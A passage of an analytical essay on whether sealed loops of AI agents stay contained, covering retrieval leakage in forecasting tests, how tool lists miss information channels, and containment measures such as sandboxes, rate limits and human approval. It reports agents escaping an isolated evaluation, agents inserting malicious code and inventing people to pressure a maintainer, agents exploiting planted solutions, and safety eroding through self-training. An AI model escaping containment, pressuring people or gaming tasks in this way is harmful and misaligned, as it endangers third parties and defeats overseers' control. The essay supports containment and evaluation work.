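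The period matters because closure can end at any time. *FutureSim* (2026) replays real events to agents in order and updates the documents they can read at each step. Between updates, the agents have no source of news about later events.

It is tempting to keep the live web and just filter out recent pages, but this doesn't work well. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for information on 393 forecasting questions that already had answers, and told the search engine to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page gave a strong hint from after the cutoff. For 41% and 55%, a page directly revealed the answer. (A language model made these judgments. It gave the same score as human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most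 disagreements were small.)

Some of the pages had changed since their original date, and others were old articles with links to current news in the margin. One page had a timeline of US-Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025 that mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The leaks also made a model look much better at forecasting. El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, the model scored 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.11 with pages that contained strong hints or the answer.

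A frozen collection is safer, but somebody has to check its dates too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens of text that was supposed to date from 1913 or earlier. The model still picked up information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both leaks to journals and other series that began before 1914. The catalog sometimes gave the year a series started instead of the year a volume appeared.

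In the worst case, the model correctly described and dated only 0.1% of the events after the cutoff. But it did so for only 6.2% of the events before the cutoff, so it would probably have missed most later events even if its training data had fully covered them. The leak rate should therefore be compared with 6.2% rather than 100%.

The question can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about this in tests on past events. Suppose someone asks in 2026 whether the bridge will shut before 2030, and the agent knows the tester already has the answer. The agent can infer that the bridge has shut, because "no" couldn't be confirmed until 2030.

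### Open on paper, closed in practice

A third answer is that an agent may have plenty of open channels but be closed in practice because it ignores or misreads what comes in. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, which provides the best evidence for this, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments and counted how often the agents saw them and how often they used them. In AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, agents saw a description of a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80% of attempts and used it in 37% to 50%.

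Some of these agents may have avoided using the solution because it looked like cheating. Either way, access to information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it.

But these habits are a poor basis for calling an agent closed. One model used the AppWorld solution in 6.3% of single attempts, but when given ten attempts at each task, it used the solution at least once on 41.5% of tasks. Another model used 18% of the solutions it found on Terminal-Bench when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length. Engländer and colleagues also didn't test the strongest models.

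Jain's results suggest how quickly such habits can change. Cursor gave agents real software bugs that people had already fixed, and reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had looked up the known fix instead of working one out. When Cursor removed the projects' version history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The older Opus 4.6, which had started with access to the same channels, lost less than one percentage point.

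Cursor sells a competing model, but that model's score fell even further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The size of the drop depends partly on the prompts. OpenAI's models generally showed smaller drops, so not all newer models behave this way.

Misreading an input doesn't necessarily close a channel either. If the agent always reads "open" as "shut" and "shut" as "open", its plans are wrong every day, but they still depend completely on the state of the bridge, and anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the full bit. The channel closes only if the agent's reading doesn't depend on the notice.

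A page that the agent reads and ignores also differs from one it never opens, because the ignored page stays in the conversation record, which is part of the loop's state. The agent, or another model that reads the record, might use it later.

### Why a list of tools is not a list of channels

People often describe an agent's access by listing the tools it may use. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, has a label for whether a tool deals with an "open world" of outside entities or a closed domain. According to the project's blog, the label is only a hint, which nothing enforces and a dishonest developer could set wrongly. The meaning of "outside" also varies. It might be anything beyond one computer or anything beyond a company's network.

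A tool can be accurately labeled closed and still give an agent outside information. The Model Context Protocol's documentation gives web search as an example of an open tool and memory access as an example of a closed one. But if the delivery agent saved the council's notice last week, its memory contains outside information. If other agents can write to the same memory, new information can arrive through it at any time.

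The channels also depend on how tools combine. Suppose one agent has a browser and another can only read and write files, but they share a folder. The first agent saves the notice there and the second reads it. The second agent now has news from the web, although its tool list includes only file tools. If ten agents share the folder, it creates 90 one-way routes between them.

A list of tools also leaves out other inputs, such as memory limits and silence. It describes what the designers allow, which may differ from what the software makes possible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an evaluation environment meant to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared internal service and later reached the internet.

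A more reliable method is to start from the target and trace how facts about it could reach the agent. One path runs from the bridge through the crack sensor, the engineer, the council's notice, the first agent's browser and the shared folder to the second agent. Removing the second agent's browser doesn't break this path. The second agent is closed with respect to the bridge only if every such path is broken somewhere.

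### When "this loop is closed" can be checked

The claim that a group of agents is closed is too vague to test unless it names the target, the time span, the channels examined and the evidence for each channel. It must also specify which agents, files and weights belong to the loop.

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, come close to this. They turned 300 events from 2026 into forecasting questions and let models search the live web, so they had to show that the models couldn't look up the outcomes.

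| Part of the claim | Ma and colleagues' test | The delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The outcomes of 300 events | Whether the bridge is open |
| Time span | Up to the day before each outcome's recorded date | Monday at 9 a.m. to Friday at 5 p.m. |
| Channels examined | Training data, the search tool and the text of its results | All the inputs in the inventory |
| Evidence | Recorded cutoff dates for the models, a search limit they can't change, a filter on the results and an audit | Network logs, file comparisons, software versions and trial runs |

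In a separate comparison, four models scored 13 to 16 points lower on a 100-point scale when the filter was added to the date limit. Blocking leaks doesn't account for all of that drop, because the filter also removed some permitted material, such as schedules of future events.

For the audit, a language model checked 10,000 search results that had passed the filter and found facts from after the cutoff in 137 of them, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the other results. This is strong evidence that the rate is low, but the model could still have missed leaks in about 0.3% of the other results, which would bring the total to roughly 1.7%.

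A low leak rate per result can still affect many forecasts. In the comparison with four models, about seven results per attempt passed the filter. If leaks are spread evenly and independently, about 9% of attempts would include at least one.

One question shows why the time span has to be precise. Models had to name the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. The recorded date was June 8, so they could read anything up to June 7, but a report from that day already named all three drivers. One model found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts, while the same model with a different reasoning setting didn't search and was wrong every time.

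Ma and colleagues also list channels they couldn't rule out, including hidden caches at the companies that host the models and clues in the wording of the questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that all such studies list the leaks that remain possible. Such a list makes a claim of closure more useful, because others know where to look for a mistake.

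Trial runs can miss a rare leak. If a channel leaks in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will show no leak, and it takes about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, the result applies only to similar runs, and the difference between the two Opus models suggests that a newer model needs new tests.

Krakauer and colleagues derive a condition that could serve as another check and doesn't require knowing the truth about the target. If a loop is closed with respect to its whole environment, its earlier states don't help predict its next state once the present state is known. Suppose the agent writes a plan on Monday, has no trace of it in its files on Tuesday, and follows it exactly on Wednesday. The loop fails the check, and the plan probably survived outside it, perhaps in a shared cache. Passing proves less than failing, since an agent that reads an unpredictable notice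 every day isn't closed but could also pass.

The second premise of the natural brake argument needs a claim of this kind whose target is whatever the escalation depends on. That claim would need new evidence whenever the model, the tools or the other agents changed.

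## What follows for containing a loop of AI agents?

Closure limits only what a loop can learn. People who want to contain AI agents usually also want to limit what the agents can do to the world, and neither limit guarantees the other.

### Limits on reading and limits on acting

Suppose the delivery agents receive a fresh copy of the council's website every hour but can't send anything out. They will learn that the bridge is shut but won't be able to rebook a van. Agents at another shop get no news but can use the shop's email account and credit card. They can still send every customer the same wrong delivery date or buy fuel until the card reaches its limit.

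Reading alone can also make agents more skilled. In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model together, one to write questions and the other to answer them. The models' only outside source was a search engine with an indexed collection of documents. The model's average score on seven sets of questions was 13.4% without search, 27.0% with a simple form of search, and 32.6% after this training.

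For each kind of limit, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported one case where that limit failed to provide the other. In one test, AISI cut an agent's access to outside networks, except for a route to the language model. The agent still identified the organization and the operator's full name, and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research from what it found in its environment.

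In July 2026, AISI gave agents internet access in a cybersecurity test so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs used that access to act on real people and organizations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters for the test, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

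The two kinds of limit are hard to separate completely because many channels carry information both ways. An agent can't find out whether a server accepts a command without sending it. A ban on sending therefore also blocks every experiment on the outside world, though the agent can still read about other people's experiments.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent's commands run. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies sandboxes by three kinds of isolation. Tool isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the computer it runs on. Network isolation controls its contact with other systems. Strong host isolation with an open network protects the tester's computers but not other people's. That is roughly what happened in July, when no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

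None of these settings controls what an agent does with a connection it is allowed to have. METR's *Isolation Levels*, a guide for people who run its tests, says that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." *Before the Tool Call* (2026) points out that a sandbox can block forbidden connections and file changes, but it doesn't enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients. If the sandbox allows the shop's email service, it permits a thousand messages to strangers as well as one to a supplier.

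### Is the natural brake a safety argument?

To rely on the natural brake, we would have to know that a loop is closed with respect to whatever its escalation depends on, that it will degenerate, and that degeneration will make it less dangerous before it does serious harm. The evidence for this varies a lot between loops:

| Loop | Support for the brake |
|---|---|
| Each model trains only on its predecessor's unfiltered output, with limited batches and no saved data | Some, because the models lose rare knowledge |
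| Models with fixed weights talk to each other without a task | Weak, because the conversation narrows but continues |
| Sealed agents with a reliable code checker | Very little, because they can keep improving |
| Agents with live tools | None, unless somebody shows that the relevant channels are closed |

The loop in the top row could lose its knowledge of, say, how an old industrial control system works, and then it could no longer attack one. But the loss can take a long time. In the spin example, where each round's 50 samples contained 500 spins, 82% of the variance was left after 100 rounds. A harmful message takes only one round. A developer with a backup could also undo the loss.

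The agents in the second row keep all the skills stored in their weights. If somebody interrupts a repetitive conversation with a new request, the agents can use those skills again at once.

Degeneration could remove a model's caution before its skill. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe after training on their own generated data, and that the damage accumulated with each step. A model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests but can still carry them out is more dangerous than the original.

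There is also little reason to expect a degenerate agent to be quiet. In their study of Moltbook, Wang and colleagues describe a bot that replied several times to a post urging AI systems to overthrow humanity, each time with the same compliment about software architecture. Its replies had collapsed completely, but it kept posting. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* repeats a story about an agent that was told to save the environment, spammed other agents with advice and locked its owner out of his accounts. The story is weak evidence, because the newsletter warns that posts on the site may be pranks or the result of human prompting, but it illustrates that an agent can cause trouble without new information.

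For these reasons, the natural brake shouldn't count as a safeguard for agents that can act. At most, it is a reason to worry less about one kind of sealed training loop.

### What a trial run can show

Suppose a company seals a hundred agents in a test environment for a week, and they drift into polite repetition. If the company then gives them browsers and email accounts because they seemed to calm down by themselves, it has very little evidence about what will happen next, even though the agents are the same.

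Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five models the same questionable requests with different access to information. Averaging their results over the models gives these refusal rates:

| Access | Harmful requests refused | Requests inviting bias refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | 71% | 62% |
| Open web | 70% | 57% |

Nearly all of the drop in refusals of harmful requests came with access to Wikipedia, and the open web made little further difference, although Yu and colleagues describe a steady decline as access widens. Adding safety instructions raised the web agents' refusals of harmful requests from 70% to 80%, still below the rate without access. The models were small or cheap, and newer models may behave differently. But a company that tested any of these five without tools would have overestimated how often the model would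 refuse with them.

The pages don't have to contain dangerous instructions to have this effect. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models real web pages related to harmful requests. Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised compliance by an average of 25% compared with no page. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful content in the answers came from the model rather than the page. The page had changed what the model would say, and a trial without pages would have missed this.

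The way a page reaches the model also affects how far it complies with a harmful request. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is full compliance, answers averaged 2.66 when the model fetched the page with a tool as part of the request, and 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same content into the prompt. A trial should therefore use the same kind of channel as the deployed system, as well as similar content.

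A trial should also match the rate at which the agents will receive input after release. In a month-long trial where a person answers once a day, the agents get about 30 replies. If another system answers them every minute after release, the trial would cover only the first half hour of deployment, even if it were realistic in every other way.

Rare events become more likely as more agents run for longer. Suppose agents do something seriously harmful once in 1,000 hours of work on average. Ten agents running for a day have about a 21% chance of doing it at least once. A thousand agents running for a month would do it about 720 times.

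Longer runs can differ in kind from shorter ones because agents leave traces that later agents can use. In AISI's July test, one agent posted public offers to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. This could not have happened if each run had started with a clean environment and no shared website. The models also weren't equally risky, so a trial with one can't replace a trial with another. Only one of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine must have been among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is 21% of the Mythos 5 runs, compared with 3% of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs.

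A trial with live channels is no longer a rehearsal, because the people at the other end are real. A compromise is to let agents read live information but direct their messages and payments to a simulation. This tests what they try to do, but their later behavior depends on the simulation's replies, which may be unrealistic. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes the related point that isolation mechanisms can support a claim that an environment is isolated, but that any claim about how the system will behave in use needs further evidence.

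### Can a sealed society of agents improve and stay safe?

Wang and colleagues argue that sealing agents off makes them less safe. According to their trilemma, a society of agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and constant safety.

They start with an ideal distribution of outputs, π\*, which gives each possible output the probability it should have by human safety standards. Nearly all of that probability belongs to a set of safe outputs. Their measure of safety is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π\* and the distribution P of what the agents actually produce, so a larger divergence counts as less safe. The argument then goes like this:

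1. In each round, the agents generate N outputs, possibly filter them by their own standards, and retrain on the result.
2. Because the society is isolated, its next state depends on π\* only through its present state. By the data processing inequality, its information about human standards can't rise.
3. An output, or group of outputs, with probability p is missing from a batch with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If one output in 10,000 is a refusal to help with poisoning, a batch of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no such refusal.
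4. When neither a behavior nor anything similar appears in a batch, Wang and colleagues assume that retraining makes it less likely on average.
5. Rare safe behaviors therefore fade. The lost probability either goes to unsafe outputs or piles up on a few safe ones, and the divergence from π\* grows in both cases.

The inequality in step 2 is correct, but it gives only an upper limit, not a rate of decline. It also concerns what agents know rather than what they do. An agent could know exactly what people want and ignore it, and one with no information about human values could still be harmless if it were switched off or only sorted numbers.

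Step 4 leaves out what happens in the other batches. In the simple resampling loop, gains in those batches cancel the losses on average, for a single kind of refusal and for safe outputs as a whole. The loop loses variety, but it has no tendency to become unsafe. If 99% of its outputs are safe and it only refits to its own samples, it has a 99% chance of ending up with only safe outputs.

A model's divergence from π\* can grow even when all its answers remain safe. Suppose people want half of all refusals to be short and half to include helpful advice. If a model once matched this split but now gives 90% short refusals, its divergence has risen from 0 to 0.74 bits, although every answer is still a refusal. This measure therefore counts a loss of variety among safe answers as a loss of safety.

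A loop can become harmful because of what it selects for, for example if agents keep the outputs that other agents like best. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes agents that started out aligned but became less so because breaking the rules repeatedly earned high rewards. It presents this as a risk for agents that keep learning from interaction with the real world, so the risk isn't limited to isolated loops.

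Wang and colleagues also ran two 20-round experiments with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In one, which followed the Dr. Zero design, one agent wrote questions to train another. In the other, agents discussed topics and saved summaries in a memory. After every round, the researchers made 50 harmful requests, using prompts designed to break the models' safety training, and asked 817 questions to test their truthfulness.

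In the question-writing system, attacks succeeded more and more often, the average harm score of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to attacks declined more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

These results are worth taking seriously, especially since *Your Agent May Misevolve* found a similar decline after self-training, but they don't show that isolation caused the decline. Wang and colleagues didn't run a comparison group through the same 20 rounds with outside data, so further training of any kind might have had the same effect. The attacks were also working quite well before the agents had evolved, with an average harm score of 3.6.

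The systems may not have been isolated either. The published version of Dr. Zero depends on an outside search engine. The memory system followed *EvolveR* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose agents can query an outside knowledge base and earn rewards for matching known correct answers. Wang and colleagues call their versions isolated but don't say whether or how they removed these channels.

Moltbook, their third source of evidence, was not isolated, since people steered many of its agents and the agents could draw on their owners' files. Some of the examples can also be interpreted differently. In one, an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, and other agents warned against using it and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues count this as a collusion attack because the other agents joined in the joke, but their advice was sensible.

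Their proposed remedies further weaken the claim of impossibility. One is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and restore a safe version if they have drifted too far. Another is to filter the agents' data with fixed rules. A loop could store both the original model and the rules in its own files, so neither remedy requires new information about human values. If they work, an isolated society of agents can keep evolving within limits while staying about as safe as it was at the start. The agents would still fail to notice if people's standards changed or a situation arose that the rules didn't cover.

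Wang and colleagues also suggest adding a small amount of real-world data at regular intervals, including updated facts and human opinions. This could correct the agents' picture of human values, but it would also remove any limit that isolation had placed on their escalation. A containment plan therefore can't rely on both isolation and regular outside data.

Choosing the data carefully makes the conflict less severe, because a loop can receive fresh information about one subject while staying closed to others. For example, agents can learn that the shopkeeper prefers cautious delivery dates without learning anything about passwords or servers. A narrow channel for corrections is therefore safer than a random sample of the web.

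### Choosing the limits

No single measure limits both learning and acting well:

| Measure | Effect on what the loop learns | Effect on what it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline snapshot of documents | No news after the snapshot's date | None by itself | Useless for tasks that need current facts |
| List of permitted websites | Only what those sites contain | Limits where agents can act | A site that provides pages may also accept messages |
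| Limits on sending and spending | Blocks some experiments | Limits messages, payments and changes | Needs rules for each service |
| Rate limits | Slows learning if they cover input | Limits damage before somebody notices | One action can be enough |
| Logs of incoming data | None | None | Only useful if somebody reads them |
| Human corrections and approvals | Adds information about what people want | Can stop an action in advance | People can check only so much |

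An offline snapshot suits research on old documents or in mathematics, where agents can do a lot with computed information. Its boundary also has to cover services outside the sandbox. METR warns that some companies run their models' web search on company servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. It advises treating such a tool as internet access and leaving it off in high-risk tests, unless the tool itself is being tested.

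For agents that need current information, separate rules for reading and acting are more useful than a choice between online and offline. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system for browser agents that checks the requests the browser sends instead of individual clicks, because any lasting change to a website has to arrive as a request. The shop could allow requests that read the council's notices and block those that post comments. The review also covers sandboxes that can return to an earlier state within milliseconds, which helps with damaged files but can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

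The value of a rate limit depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's test took place over about three days, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert. A group of agents limited to ten messages an hour could send 720 in three days, compared with ten in one hour. The limit has to apply to the whole group, since a hundred agents with ten messages an hour each could send 72,000 in three days.

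Companies don't usually set commercial quotas with this in mind. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Google's limits for a code-running service as 1,000 execution requests and 500 write requests a minute in each region. The second limit allows 720,000 write requests a day in a single region, far more than anyone could review.

Without logs of incoming data, it is hard to investigate what information a loop had when it acted. The logs also provide the recorded input for comparing live and sealed copies. The agents must not be able to edit them. Logs don't stop anything, however. AISI's general security monitoring caught the July activity only after it had happened, and the institute is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test.

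Human approval is the most flexible control but the slowest. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code can run with different levels of permission, from full autonomy to approval of every tool call. A hundred agents that each make one call a minute make 6,000 calls an hour. A person who spends ten seconds on each call can check 360 an hour, or 6%. Approval therefore works only if most calls don't need it, for example because they only read permitted files, and the rest are rate-limited.

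*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Because a technical barrier can fail in this way, it makes sense to combine several of these measures. For a group of agents doing ordinary office work, a reasonable combination would be broad reading access, a short list of permitted actions, a shared limit on messages and payments, and a person who can correct or stop them. Agents searching for security holes need much tighter limits on both what they can read and what they can do, because a single fact or message could be enough to cause harm.

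Each operator can set such limits only for its own agents. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach 2026, with Harry Law) compares this to a harbor where 90 of 100 fishing boats turn back to protect whales and the other ten bring home the catch. A company whose agents wait for approval may likewise lose business to one whose agents don't. Email providers, payment companies and software platforms can help because their limits apply to every agent that uses their services.
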